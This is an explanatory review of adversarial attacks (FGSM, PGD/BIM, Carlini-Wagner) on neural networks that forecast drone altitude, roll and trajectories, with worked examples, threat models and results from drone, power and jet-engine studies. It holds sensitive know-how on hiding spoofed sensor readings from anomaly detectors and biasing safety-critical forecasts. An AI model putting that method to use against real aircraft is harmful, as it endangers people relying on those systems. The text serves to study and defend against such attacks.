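# Adversarial attacks on neural networks that predict drone states and trajectories

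## How drones predict their own motion, and what an attacker can change

Some uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs, or drones) use neural networks to forecast their next altitude, their next tilt, or their path over the coming seconds. A network learns from recorded flights, and in the air it makes each forecast from the most recent sensor readings. An adversarial attack is a small change to those readings, chosen to make the forecast wrong. Much of the research on such attacks concerns image classifiers, but the same methods work on models whose input is a series of numbers over time, such as a drone's predictor.

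*A Hybrid Delay-aware Approach towards UAV Flight Data Anomaly Detection* trains a network to forecast a drone's next roll angle (its sideways tilt) from the last five readings of ten quantities, including the roll angle itself. When the next reading arrives, the software compares it with the forecast and, if the two differ by too much, uses the forecast instead. If an attacker adds a few degrees to the reported roll angle, and then a few more, the false values soon replace the true roll angles used for the next forecast. The forecast then drifts along with them, and the gap stays small. *Towards the Security of AI-enabled UAV Anomaly Detection* demonstrates this attack in simulation on an earlier predictor of the same type. The attack shifted the reported roll angle by tens of degrees before the gap grew large enough to raise an alarm. It required no malfunction in the network, which had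 correctly learned that a drone's last few roll angles are a good guide to the next one.

### From sensors to an input window

Roll is one part of the drone's state. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a quadrotor's state as its position, velocity, attitude (the body's orientation, usually given as roll, pitch and yaw angles) and rates of turn. No single sensor measures all of this. A drone's inertial measurement unit contains gyroscopes, which measure turn rates, and accelerometers, which measure force per unit of mass. A magnetometer gives heading, a barometer gives height, a satellite receiver gives position and velocity, and some drones also have an airspeed sensor.

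Most autopilots combine these measurements with a Kalman filter rather than a neural network. The filter repeatedly predicts the new state from the old one using equations of motion, then corrects that prediction with the next measurement. The more precise the measurement is relative to the prediction, the larger the correction. An extended Kalman filter handles nonlinear motion by approximating the equations with straight lines around the current estimate. PX4, an open-source autopilot, makes predictions from inertial data at 100 or more readings per second and corrects them with slower measurements, such as height and magnetic heading, at five or more per second. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, uses a similar filter because combining many sensors makes it easier to reject one that is badly wrong, according to its documentation, *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF)*.

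Many of the "sensor readings" in this literature are the filter's output. Sarker, Dabaghian and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction*, flew a six-rotor drone whose satellite, magnetic and inertial data all passed through an extended Kalman filter before the flight controller logged them for the network. An attacker who tampers with a raw sensor on such a drone has to get the change through the filter, but one who edits the log does not.

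Before the data reach a network, software puts them on a common scale, since degrees, degrees per second and metres per second have very different ranges. Jia and colleagues used min-max normalisation, which maps each quantity's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The alternative is z-score normalization, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. *Recurrent LSTM-based UAV Trajectory Prediction with ADS-B Information* (2022) applies it to latitude and longitude, which vary only slightly over a short drone flight.

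The software then cuts the stream into fixed-length input windows. Each window is a table with one row per quantity and one column per moment. In the roll-angle example, it holds 10 quantities at 5 moments, or 50 numbers in total. Sarker and colleagues use a window of 18 quantities at 100 moments, which covers one second of flight. After each forecast, the window slides forward one step, dropping the oldest column and adding the newest.

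Successive windows therefore overlap, and with a window of five, each reading contributes to five forecasts. This constrains an attacker, because a reading on a live data stream has only one value, so any alteration to it must be the same in every window. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) objects to the usual practice of finding the best alteration for each window separately, because this can alter the same moment differently in different windows. An attacker also has to start early, since a forecast for the current moment depends on readings that have already arrived.

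### How a network turns a window into a number

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the window one moment at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. At every step, learned "gates" with values between 0 and 1 set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new reading to add and how much to pass on. After the last step, a final layer converts the result into the forecast. Jia and colleagues stacked two LSTM layers. The design's weakness is that an early reading can affect the forecast only if the network retains information about it through every later step.

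A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the window. Each filter multiplies neighbouring values by its weights and adds the results, so it responds to a short pattern such as a sudden jump in turn rate. Later layers combine these into longer patterns. Sarker and colleagues' network has three such layers, with 32, 64 and 128 filters, and outputs six numbers that estimate how much of each rotor's blades has broken off. *Extended Model-Based Learned Inertial Odometry* (Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen, 2026) uses a temporal convolutional network, a variant for sequences, to estimate how far the drone moved over half a second from the thrust and gyroscope data for that period.

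A Transformer relates every moment in the window directly to every other through self-attention. For each moment, it computes weights over all the others and forms a weighted sum. This sum ignores order, so the designer adds a signal to each reading that marks its place in time. In *AeroCast*, Ullah and Baca (2026) built a Transformer that uses two seconds of another aircraft's motion (20 readings) to forecast the next five seconds. It outputs a set of possible movements with probabilities, and its average error was about half that of the models they compared it with.

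Each of these designs is a long chain of multiplications, additions and mostly smooth functions, and this shared structure matters more to an attacker than their differences. It lets anyone with a copy of the model calculate how much the forecast would change if a given reading changed slightly. Training relies on the same kind of calculation.

### What a wrong forecast does

How much harm a wrong forecast causes depends on what the drone uses it for.

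In planning, the forecast helps to choose the next manoeuvre. The controller of Rao and colleagues tests many sequences of motor commands on the learned model and picks one that the model predicts will take the drone where it should go. If the model is wrong, the drone carries out commands chosen for a motion that will not happen. In long forecasts, errors can also build up. Many models predict one step ahead and feed the result back in as the input for the next step, so, as Rao and colleagues show, a small early error shifts every later input and can grow into a large one. When the forecast concerns another aircraft, as in *AeroCast*, an error will probably make the drone dodge needlessly or fail to dodge when it should.

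A drone can also use a forecast to replace a measurement it has lost. *Semi-Aerodynamic Model Aided Invariant Kalman Filtering for UAV Full-State Estimation* (2023) describes an LSTM, trained on about 40 minutes of flight, that estimates the angles at which air meets the aircraft when satellite positioning is unavailable. Kuruppu Arachchige and Kämäräinen feed their network's estimate of distance into a Kalman filter as if it were a measurement. Inertial navigation of this sort can take over temporarily when darkness or smoke makes the cameras unusable. This use of forecasts is arguably the most exposed, because a wrong forecast goes directly into the drone's estimate of its own state and the drone lacks the measurement that would have revealed the error.

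The roll-angle example shows the remaining use of forecasts, which is to check sensor readings. The software calculates the residual, the difference between the measured value and the forecast, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. A wrong forecast can hide a false reading by moving towards it, or cause a false alarm by moving away from a true one. After a false alarm, a system that replaces suspect readings would swap a good value for a bad one. False alarms also happen without an attacker. Jia and colleagues found that an earlier LSTM lagged behind the drone in turns, where it wrongly flagged 79% of normal readings.

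### Measuring the error

Three measures of forecast error recur in the experiments. For $n$ forecasts $\hat{y}_i$ of true values $y_i$ with mean $\bar{y}$, they are:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|$$

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a prediction error. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is in the same units but gives large errors more weight, because it squares the errors before averaging them. For example, *Multi-Agent Inverted Transformer for Flight Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports similar MAEs (27.9 and 32.0) but quite different RMSEs (37.8 and 55.8) for two models that forecast aircraft altitude one step ahead. The second model makes more large errors, which matter most for safety.

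R² has no units. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. It can measure how well a model estimates any quantity, not only motion. For example, *DPAD* (2025), which presents a defence for drone predictors, reports an R² that rises from 0.685 to 0.943 for estimates of an attack's strength.

All three are averages over a test set, and an average can hide a short, dangerous stretch of flight. The earlier LSTM that Jia and colleagues examined had a mean absolute error of 0.81 over the whole flight and 3.56 in the turns.

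### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

An adversarial perturbation differs from random noise more in its direction than in its size. A simplified predictor might multiply each of the 50 numbers in the roll-angle window by a weight of equal size and add up the results. Random errors in those numbers mostly cancel, so their combined effect is typically about √50, or 7, times that of a single error. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can choose 50 errors of the same size that all push the forecast in the same direction, moving it about seven times as far as random errors typically would. Real networks are more complex, but they respond to small changes in roughly the same way.

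The ordinary sensor faults listed by PX4 include sudden jumps in bias, saturation (a reading held at the sensor's limit) and stuck data. Such a fault can be much larger than an adversarial perturbation, but it isn't designed to exploit the model, and comparison with a second sensor will often reveal it.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data or the model itself during training, from evasion attacks, which alter the inputs of a trained model. Adversarial perturbations of flight readings are evasion attacks. They can work on a model that has not been poisoned, and its forecasts become accurate again once the altered readings have left its input window.

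A threat model describes the attacker's goal and means. The goal may be any large error (an untargeted attack) or one particular error (a targeted attack). Success is easy to define for an attack on a classifier, because the label is either right or wrong. *DTP-Attack* (2026) points out that the objective is harder to specify for trajectory models, because they output continuous coordinates. The attacker has to decide how large the error must be and in which direction. *INTARG* (2026) mentions goals specific to forecasting, such as steering a forecast or giving it a steady bias. With a steady bias, for instance, a drone's altitude forecasts might all be two metres too high.

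Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model in full, including its structure and training data. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and says its main use is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. The attacker can work around this limit with a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, computing the perturbation on it, and applying that perturbation to the real target. Raja and colleagues assumed an attacker between these two cases, who works out average gradients offline from flights similar to the one under attack, because the model's parameters would not usually be available during the flight.

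Laboratory work takes the attacker's access for granted more easily than any other part of the threat model. Changing stored data takes a few lines of code and gives exact control over every number in the model's input window. Changing data on a radio link requires breaking into the link, and it helps only if the model's input travels over that link. According to *Systematic review of trends in deep learning for UAV cybersecurity* (Tariq, Ahanger and Ahmed, 2026), such break-ins are possible where encryption and authentication are weak. Changing what a sensor measures, for example with counterfeit satellite signals or with sound, requires no access to the software. But the attacker then controls only the quantities the signal affects, and only as precisely as the hardware and the Kalman filter allow.

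The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker can change the input. Studies usually limit either the largest change to any single reading (the maximum norm) or the square root of the sum of all squared changes (the Euclidean norm). They set a limit because larger perturbations are easier to detect, as *Fre-CW* (2025) notes. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) also limits the share of time steps that the attacker may alter, and scales ε to the variance of the input.

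Budgets in normalised units have to be converted to physical units to show how much an attacker can change the flight data. If roll angles in the training data run from −45° to 45° and airspeeds from 0 to 20 metres per second, then after min-max normalisation an ε of 0.05 allows a change of up to 4.5° in every roll reading and up to 1 metre per second in every airspeed reading. Whether anyone would notice these changes depends on how steady the flight is and how noisy the sensors are, neither of which ε measures.

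## How FGSM, PGD and CW attacks work on a regression model

Training a neural network adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct answer. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss would change if each reading in the window changed slightly. The resulting slopes, one for each reading, form the gradient, written ∇ₓL. Where a slope is positive, raising that reading slightly makes the forecast worse.

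The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in a direction set by the gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones. Both stay within a fixed perturbation budget ε. The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack instead searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen effect. FGSM and PGD can be used on forecasters almost exactly as on image classifiers, but CW needs a new definition of a successful attack.

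A predictor with only two readings is enough to show the arithmetic. It assumes that the drone will keep climbing at its latest rate:

$$\hat{y} = x_2 + (x_2 - x_1) = 2x_2 - x_1$$

If the last two altitudes are x₁ = 10.0 m and x₂ = 10.2 m, the forecast is 10.4 m. The drone reaches 10.5 m, so the error without any attack is 0.1 m.

### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest of these attacks:

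$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here y is the correct answer. The attacker calculates the gradient once and moves each reading by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its slope.

With squared error as the loss, the gradient for the altitude predictor is 2(ŷ − y) times the predictor's weights, which are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Since ŷ − y is −0.1, the gradient is +0.2 for x₁ and −0.4 for x₂. With ε = 0.1 m, FGSM therefore raises x₁ to 10.1 m and lowers x₂ to 10.1 m. The drone now seems to have stopped climbing, so the forecast falls to 10.1 m and the error grows from 0.1 m to 0.4 m.

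FGSM changes x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, even though x₂ affects the output twice as much. This is the right choice when the budget limits each reading separately, because using the whole allowance on x₁ doesn't reduce the allowance for x₂. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with n inputs whose weights have an average size m, the output moves by εmn. In the example, that is 0.1 × 1.5 × 2, or 0.3 metres.

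For a linear model like this one, no other change within the budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For neural networks FGSM is only an approximation, but they argued that it is often a good one, because designers make networks such as LSTMs behave in nearly linear ways to make them easier to train.

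### BIM and PGD: many steps

A single large step relies on slopes that the attacker measured at the starting point. In a nonlinear model they may be wrong by the end of the step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, dealt with this by taking small steps of size α and recalculating the gradient after each. Their basic iterative method (BIM) is:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x'_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x'_k, y))\}$$

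If a step moves a reading more than ε from its original value, the clipping function sets the reading to the nearest edge of the allowed range. With a step size of α = 0.025 m, four steps lower the altitude forecast from 10.4 m to 10.325, 10.25, 10.175 and 10.1 m. A fifth step would move both readings past the ε limit, so clipping cancels it.

Each step must start from the series produced by the previous step. The pseudocode in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) calculates the gradient at the altered series but wrongly adds the step to the original one, so no reading can move by more than α. In the altitude example, the error would stop at 0.175 m however long the loop ran. Mode and Hoque used 200 steps of 0.001 with ε = 0.2, so the printed loop could change each reading by only a two-hundredth of the allowed amount. Since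 their BIM attacks did more damage than FGSM with the same ε, the mistake is probably in the printed algorithm and not in the code that produced the results. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) prints the correct update.

PGD usually starts from a random point within the perturbation budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this version the standard test of a model's robustness. They also ran it from several starting points and kept the most damaging result. Papers use the names inconsistently. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, call their attack on regression networks PGD, although it starts from the original input.

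On the linear altitude predictor, PGD cannot do better than FGSM. The predictor's weights are the same everywhere, so PGD gains nothing by recalculating them, and its small steps lead to the same corner of the budget as FGSM's single large step. A random start can make the result worse. About a quarter of starting points put the forecast above the true 10.5 m. From there the gradient points upwards, and the attack ends at 10.7 m, an error of only 0.2 m. Running PGD from several starts makes this outcome unlikely.

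A neural network is different because its slopes change with the input. Suppose that a network behaves like the altitude predictor while the drone climbs by at least 0.1 m per reading, but has learned that slower climbs tend to speed up again. Below that rate, its forecast is x₁ + 0.2 m. FGSM still moves both readings to 10.1 m, because it uses the slopes at the starting point. This reduces the climb to zero, where the forecast is 10.3 m and the error 0.2 m. PGD recalculates the slopes after the climb falls below 0.1 m and moves x₁ back to 10.0 m while keeping x₂ at 10.1 m. The forecast is then 10.2 m and the error 0.3 m.

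PGD's advantage over FGSM depends on how nonlinear the model is within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues tested an image classifier that they had trained to resist attack. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. They also found that with small budgets, the loss is often so close to linear that the two attacks produce similar perturbations. If PGD does clearly less damage than FGSM to a forecaster at the same ε, PGD is probably badly configured, for example with steps too few or too small to use up the budget.

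### How wrong is wrong enough?

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it pushes the input across the boundary between two classes. Regression has "no natural margin" to cross, as Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) observe in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*. A forecasting model's output instead changes with every change in its input.

If a drone really is 10 cm higher, its altitude forecast should change. Nguyen and Raff point out that many defences for classifiers try to keep the output constant under small perturbations, which would make a regression model useless. A designer can instead limit the rate of change. If the output never moves by more than K times the change in the input, no attack of size ε can shift it by more than Kε. For the altitude predictor, K is 3 when the attack is limited on each reading, which gives the 0.3 m shift that FGSM achieved. The predictor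 needs that sensitivity to extrapolate a climb, and a model with a lower K would follow real changes of speed less closely. Nguyen and Raff therefore propose a defence that penalises a change in output only when it is larger than the difference between the correct answers for neighbouring training examples.

A regression model has no class boundary to cross, so an attacker, or a researcher measuring an attack, has to define success. According to *UniAda* (2026), an attack on driving models, the usual solution is to count an attack as successful when it moves the output by more than a set threshold. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) tried two approaches on models that predict steering angles. One divided the angles into "left", "straight" and "right" and attacked the resulting classifier, and the other attacked the angle directly. Success rates for regression therefore mean little without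 the threshold, since an altitude attack that always succeeds at 0.2 m may never succeed at 2 m.

The attacker can also choose a target value y*. FGSM and PGD then compute the loss against y* and subtract the step instead of adding it, which moves the forecast towards the target. For a forecaster with several outputs, the target can be a whole sequence, as in *Fre-CW*. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) adds semi-targeted attacks, which only have to keep the forecast within chosen upper and lower limits. It also warns against judging harm by the attacker's success alone, because an attack that misses its target widely can still make the forecast very bad.

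### CW: the smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Instead of asking how much damage a given budget allows, they asked how small a change can be and still make a classifier choose a particular wrong class. Their attack minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

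The first term is the size of the change δ. The second is a penalty f, weighted by the constant c, which is zero or less once the attack has succeeded. For a classifier, a good choice of f is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, with negative values set to zero. Among the seven penalties that Carlini and Wagner compared, the worst needed changes about three times as large as the best.

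A forecaster has no class scores, so this penalty cannot be used. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, replaced it with the amount by which the output still falls short of a required shift t:

$$f(x') = \max\{g(x) + t - g(x'),\, 0\}$$

Here g is the regression model, x the original input and x' the altered one. This version pushes the output up, and reversing the signs pushes it down. The search runs as follows:

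1. Choose a value of c and a random starting point.
2. Move the input in small steps that reduce the sum of the two terms, recording the smallest change so far that achieves the full shift.
3. If the attack succeeded, lower c to give more weight to keeping the change small. If it failed, raise c.
4. Repeat with the new c, halving the range of possible values each time.

The CW attack keeps every input between 0 and 1 by adjusting an unrestricted variable ω and setting x' = ½(tanh(ω) + 1). This suits image pixels and min-max normalised readings. Z-scored readings have no fixed limits, so the attacker would have to choose some, such as the limits of the sensor.

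In the altitude example, suppose that a CW attacker wants the same 0.3 m drop in the forecast that FGSM produced. The smallest change in the Euclidean norm that achieves this is proportional to the weights, so it alters x₂ twice as much as x₁. This change is (+0.06, −0.12), which gives readings of 10.06 m and 10.08 m and a forecast of 10.1 m. Its length is 0.134 m, against 0.141 m for FGSM's (+0.1, −0.1). The difference is small because there are only two readings with fairly similar weights. It would be larger in a window where a few readings matter much more than the rest. The CW change also exceeds FGSM's limit of 10 cm per reading, since it moves x₂ by 12 cm. Which change is harder to detect depends on whether the detector checks for large jumps in single readings or for the combined size of many deviations.

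In the example, c determines whether the attack changes the input at all. Each metre of change in the best direction moves the forecast by √5, or about 2.24, metres, so the penalty weighted by c falls by more than the size of the change only if c is greater than 1/2.24, or about 0.45. Below that value the best attack leaves the input unchanged, and above it the best attack moves the forecast all the way to the target. Carlini and Wagner derive the same condition for networks, where the slope varies and the right c has to be found by trial.

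Meng and colleagues compared their CW attack with an iterative FGSM attack that used the same penalty. The models estimated a driver's drowsiness, or a person's reaction time, from electrical brain signals (EEG), and the attacks had to raise the output by 0.2. Both succeeded in about 99% of cases or more. On a small neural network that estimated drowsiness, trained and tested on the same people, the average change to the input had a length of 0.59 for CW and 1.73 for iterative FGSM. CW raised the average output by almost exactly 0.2, while iterative FGSM overshot to about 0.25. Random noise of length 1.87 never succeeded and left the average output unchanged to four decimal places. CW took much longer to compute than iterative FGSM.

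### Attacking a forecast before the truth is known

FGSM and PGD, as written above, use the correct answer y. A stored image can already have a label, but the correct answer to a forecast is a future measurement. An attacker on a live data stream would have to alter x₁ and x₂ before the drone reached 10.5 m, and therefore before y was known.

The common substitute for the true value is the model's own forecast for the unaltered input. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* and *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) both use it. The attack then tries to move the forecast as far as possible from the original one. Classification studies do something similar. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues made their attacks without the test labels, which works because a classifier rarely gives its predicted class a probability of exactly 1, so the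 gradient of its usual loss is rarely zero.

With squared error, FGSM fails if y is the model's own forecast, because the gradient contains the factor ŷ − y, which is then exactly zero at the starting point. The sign of the gradient is also zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Balda and colleagues identify this problem and solve it by starting from a random point nearby. If x₁ starts 1 cm too high, the altitude forecast is 10.39 m instead of 10.4 m, and the attack pushes it down to 10.1 m, whereas starting 1 cm too low leads the attack to push it up to 10.7 m.

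Both results are 0.3 m from the original forecast, so the attacker cannot rank them. Their errors relative to the true altitude, however, are 0.4 m and 0.2 m. With a smaller budget, the attack can even make the forecast more accurate. If ε is 0.03 m, the upward attack raises the forecast to 10.49 m and cuts the error from 0.1 m to 0.01 m.

An attacker who cares about the direction of the error can use the slope of the forecast itself instead of the slope of a loss. To lower the altitude forecast, the attacker raises the readings with negative weights and lowers those with positive ones. This requires neither the true future value nor a random start. The penalty of Meng and colleagues also requires neither, because it compares the new output with the old output plus a fixed shift. A directional objective also fits most practical goals better, because forecasts that are too high usually have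 different consequences for a drone than forecasts that are too low.

### An early drone study: DroNet

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied regression attacks to drones in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, which they believed was the first study of its kind. They attacked DroNet, a convolutional network that predicts a steering angle and a probability of collision from a camera image. DroNet handles each image separately, so the study does not show how the attacks would work on a sequence of sensor readings. They assumed that the attacker knows the whole model and alters the images on the drone's Wi-Fi link.

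Their non-targeted attack takes a single step, like FGSM, but avoids the zero gradient by using the slopes of the two outputs instead of the slope of a loss. Marcello (2025) describes the steps in lecture slides with the same title as the paper. For each pixel, the attack adds the absolute sizes of the pixel's effects on steering and on collision probability, and it keeps only the pixels with the largest totals. It then moves each of these by a fixed amount θ in the direction that raises the sum of the two outputs. In one set of example images, the attack changed a quarter of the pixels by 0.005, slightly more than one of the 255 steps between black and white. Hardly visible changes could take the collision probability from 0 to 1. One weakness is that a pixel that raises one output and lowers the other by a similar amount ranks high in the selection but does little to the sum.

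The second attack is a version of CW. It looks for the smallest change to the image that moves the pair of outputs by at least τ:

$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \ge \tau$$

The results below include the success rate after adversarial training, in which Tian and colleagues retrained DroNet on attacked images. The size of the change to an image is given as a fraction of the image's Euclidean norm.

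| Required output change τ | Average change to image | Average output change | Success, no defence | Success after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 0.12 | 100% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 10.9% | 0.28 | 99.9% | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | 16.3% | 0.52 | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| 0.75 | 18.6% | 0.72 | 93.7% | 87.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.9% | 0.90 | 89.2% | 81.3% |

Most attacks succeeded, but the larger shifts needed large changes to the image. If a typical pixel is at half of full brightness, a 25% change is about 32 of 255 grey levels, which a person would probably notice. Tian and colleagues describe their adversarial images as imperceptible, which is more plausible for the smaller values of τ.

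They call this attack targeted because it has to produce an error of a set size. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) argues that both attacks are in effect untargeted, since the attacker has no control over the outcome and might even improve the network's performance. The formula supports this objection for the second attack, because a shift of 0.5 counts as success whether it turns the drone left or right, or raises or lowers the collision probability. To steer the drone in a particular direction, an attacker would need a directional penalty like the one Meng and colleagues used.

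Speed is another obstacle, because only the single-step attack comes close to keeping up with a live video stream. On a workstation with four graphics processors, it took about 0.1 seconds per image. The optimisation attack took about 7.4 seconds because it ran 1,000 gradient steps for each of ten values of c.

Adversarial training lowered the success rates by only 2 to 8 percentage points and took 16.5 hours, compared with 4.1 hours for normal training. Marcello notes that the paper leaves the exact training conditions unclear. Tian and colleagues also tried defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the outputs and internal activity of the first, hoping to make the second network less sensitive to small changes. At τ = 0.25, the best setting reduced the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 61.2%, but with other settings it stayed between 73.5% and 99.9%.

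Distillation can make the gradient harder to use without removing the small changes that fool the model. On image classifiers, it appeared to cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then broke it every time with a better objective. Tian and colleagues tested DroNet against a CW-style attack, which is a stronger test than FGSM, but an attacker who adapted the objective to the distilled network might still do better than 61%.

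### From one window to a flight

The altitude attack changed one window and one forecast. On a live stream, the window then moves forward and x₂ becomes the older of the two readings, so its weight changes from 2 to −1. Lowering x₂ by 0.1 m reduced the first forecast, but the same false value raises the next one.

The next true reading is 10.5 m, so the unattacked forecast for the following moment would be 10.8 m. An attack on this window alone could lower it by 0.3 m. But the attacker has already reported x₂ as 10.1 m, so lowering the new reading can reduce the forecast only to 10.7 m, a drop of 0.1 m. The attacker could keep the errors at 0.3 m by making one forecast too low and the next too high. To create a steady bias, the attacker can do no better with this predictor than report every altitude 0.1 m too low, which lowers every forecast by 0.1 m. Tests that attack each window separately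 can therefore overstate the steady bias an attacker could sustain in flight, by a factor of three in this example.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) avoids this mistake by choosing one attack signal for the whole series to maximise the average error over all the overlapping windows. The signal must also not raise the alarm rate of a detector that the attacker is assumed to know. *INTARG* instead alters the data only when the model is confident and the expected error is largest. It increased forecast error by up to 2.42 times while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps.

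Sensors that measure related quantities add a further constraint. FGSM treats every number in the window as independent, but a drone's altitude, vertical speed and acceleration must be consistent with each other. If the readings in the example arrive ten times a second, the true altitudes imply a climb of 2 metres per second. The altered altitudes imply no climb, but an unaltered vertical-speed reading would still show about 2 metres per second, so comparing the two would expose the attack. The attacker can add such relationships to the optimisation as constraints, and Balda and colleagues show that their formulation accepts any convex constraint. Each added constraint leaves fewer changes to choose from, so the largest possible error can only stay the same or shrink.

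Shorter windows also generally require larger changes to each reading for the same effect. An image contains many thousands of pixels, and tiny changes to all of them add up, while a flight window may contain only about 50 numbers. When Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked classifiers on 85 time series datasets, the one with the shortest series, of 24 values each, was the second hardest to attack.

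Those changes are also easier to see than changes to an image. Kurakin and colleagues limited most of their experiments to changes of at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, which people perceive as slight noise if they notice them at all. In a plot of altitude against time, an FGSM attack appears as readings that jump by exactly ε above or below a smooth curve. Such jumps are harder to see in an irregular signal, such as the brain signals that Meng and colleagues altered, which overlapped the originals almost completely when plotted. The altitude of a drone in a steady climb is much smoother. If the attacker alters the raw sensor readings, a Kalman filter may remove part of the jitter before it reaches the network.

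## Tests on electricity and aircraft-engine forecasts

Much of the early work on attacking forecasting networks used public data on household electricity use, share prices and simulated jet engines. A network that forecasts electricity demand has the same form as one that predicts a drone's altitude, since both use a window of recent readings to predict a future value. In these tests, attacks raised the error by between almost nothing and more than 2,700%, but much of that variation has little to do with the attacks themselves.

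### Household power and share prices

Mode and Hoque wrote in 2020 that they knew of no earlier attack on neural networks that forecast from several time series at once. Their main dataset records one household's electricity use every minute for almost four years. They converted it to hourly values and trained three networks to forecast the next hour's consumption from the previous 14 hours of seven quantities, including voltage, current and consumption. The networks were a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. They tested the networks on the last year of data.

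With ε = 0.2 on normalised readings, FGSM raised the RMSE of the CNN by 19.9%, the LSTM by 12.3% and the GRU by 11%. BIM raised it by 25.9%, 22.9% and 21.7%, respectively. If the normalisation was min-max, the attacker could change each reading by up to a fifth of its full range, so the increases look surprisingly small, possibly because the attack left the most informative input unaltered. Mode and Hoque describe altered versions of reactive power and of "the remaining five" inputs, which makes six out of seven. The seventh may have been past consumption, which is probably the best guide to future consumption.

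Some forecasts changed far more than average. For hour 161 of the test, the CNN forecast 2.10 kW without an attack, 1.36 kW after FGSM and 0.37 kW after BIM. For hour 219, the forecast rose from 4.51 kW to 5.24 kW after FGSM and 6.94 kW after BIM. Mode and Hoque picked these hours as illustrations, so these changes are probably among the largest. An electricity supplier that relied on the altered forecasts would generate too little power in hour 161 and too much in hour 219.

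In a repeat of the experiment on Google's share price, the networks forecast the next day's opening price from the previous 60 days. FGSM raised the RMSE by 13% to 16% and BIM by 27% to 35%. The CNN was again the most sensitive of the three networks. On both datasets, a larger ε made BIM steadily more damaging but made little difference to FGSM, as expected of nonlinear models.

### The remaining life of aircraft engines

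Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, applied the same two attacks to networks that estimate how long an engine can run before it fails. They used C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines with 21 sensors each. The readings from seven sensors never changed, which left 14. The LSTM and GRU used windows of 80 operating cycles, and the CNN used 100. The test covered the 37 engines with at least 150 cycles of data, because the networks are more accurate with a longer history.

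The budget was ε = 0.3, and BIM took 100 steps of 0.003. The RMSEs under attack in this table follow from the percentages that Mode and Hoque report:

| Model | RMSE without attack | RMSE after FGSM | RMSE after BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.92 | 26.2 (+231%) | 39.1 (+394%) |
| LSTM | 5.83 | 19.5 (+234%) | 32.1 (+451%) |
| GRU | 5.77 | 17.0 (+194%) | 31.5 (+446%) |

If the estimate is too high, engineers delay maintenance and a worn engine may fail in flight. If it is too low, they take a healthy engine out of service, which wastes flight time, labour and money. FGSM and BIM, as used here, can cause either error, so an attacker who wanted engines to fail would need an objective that makes the attack only raise the estimate.

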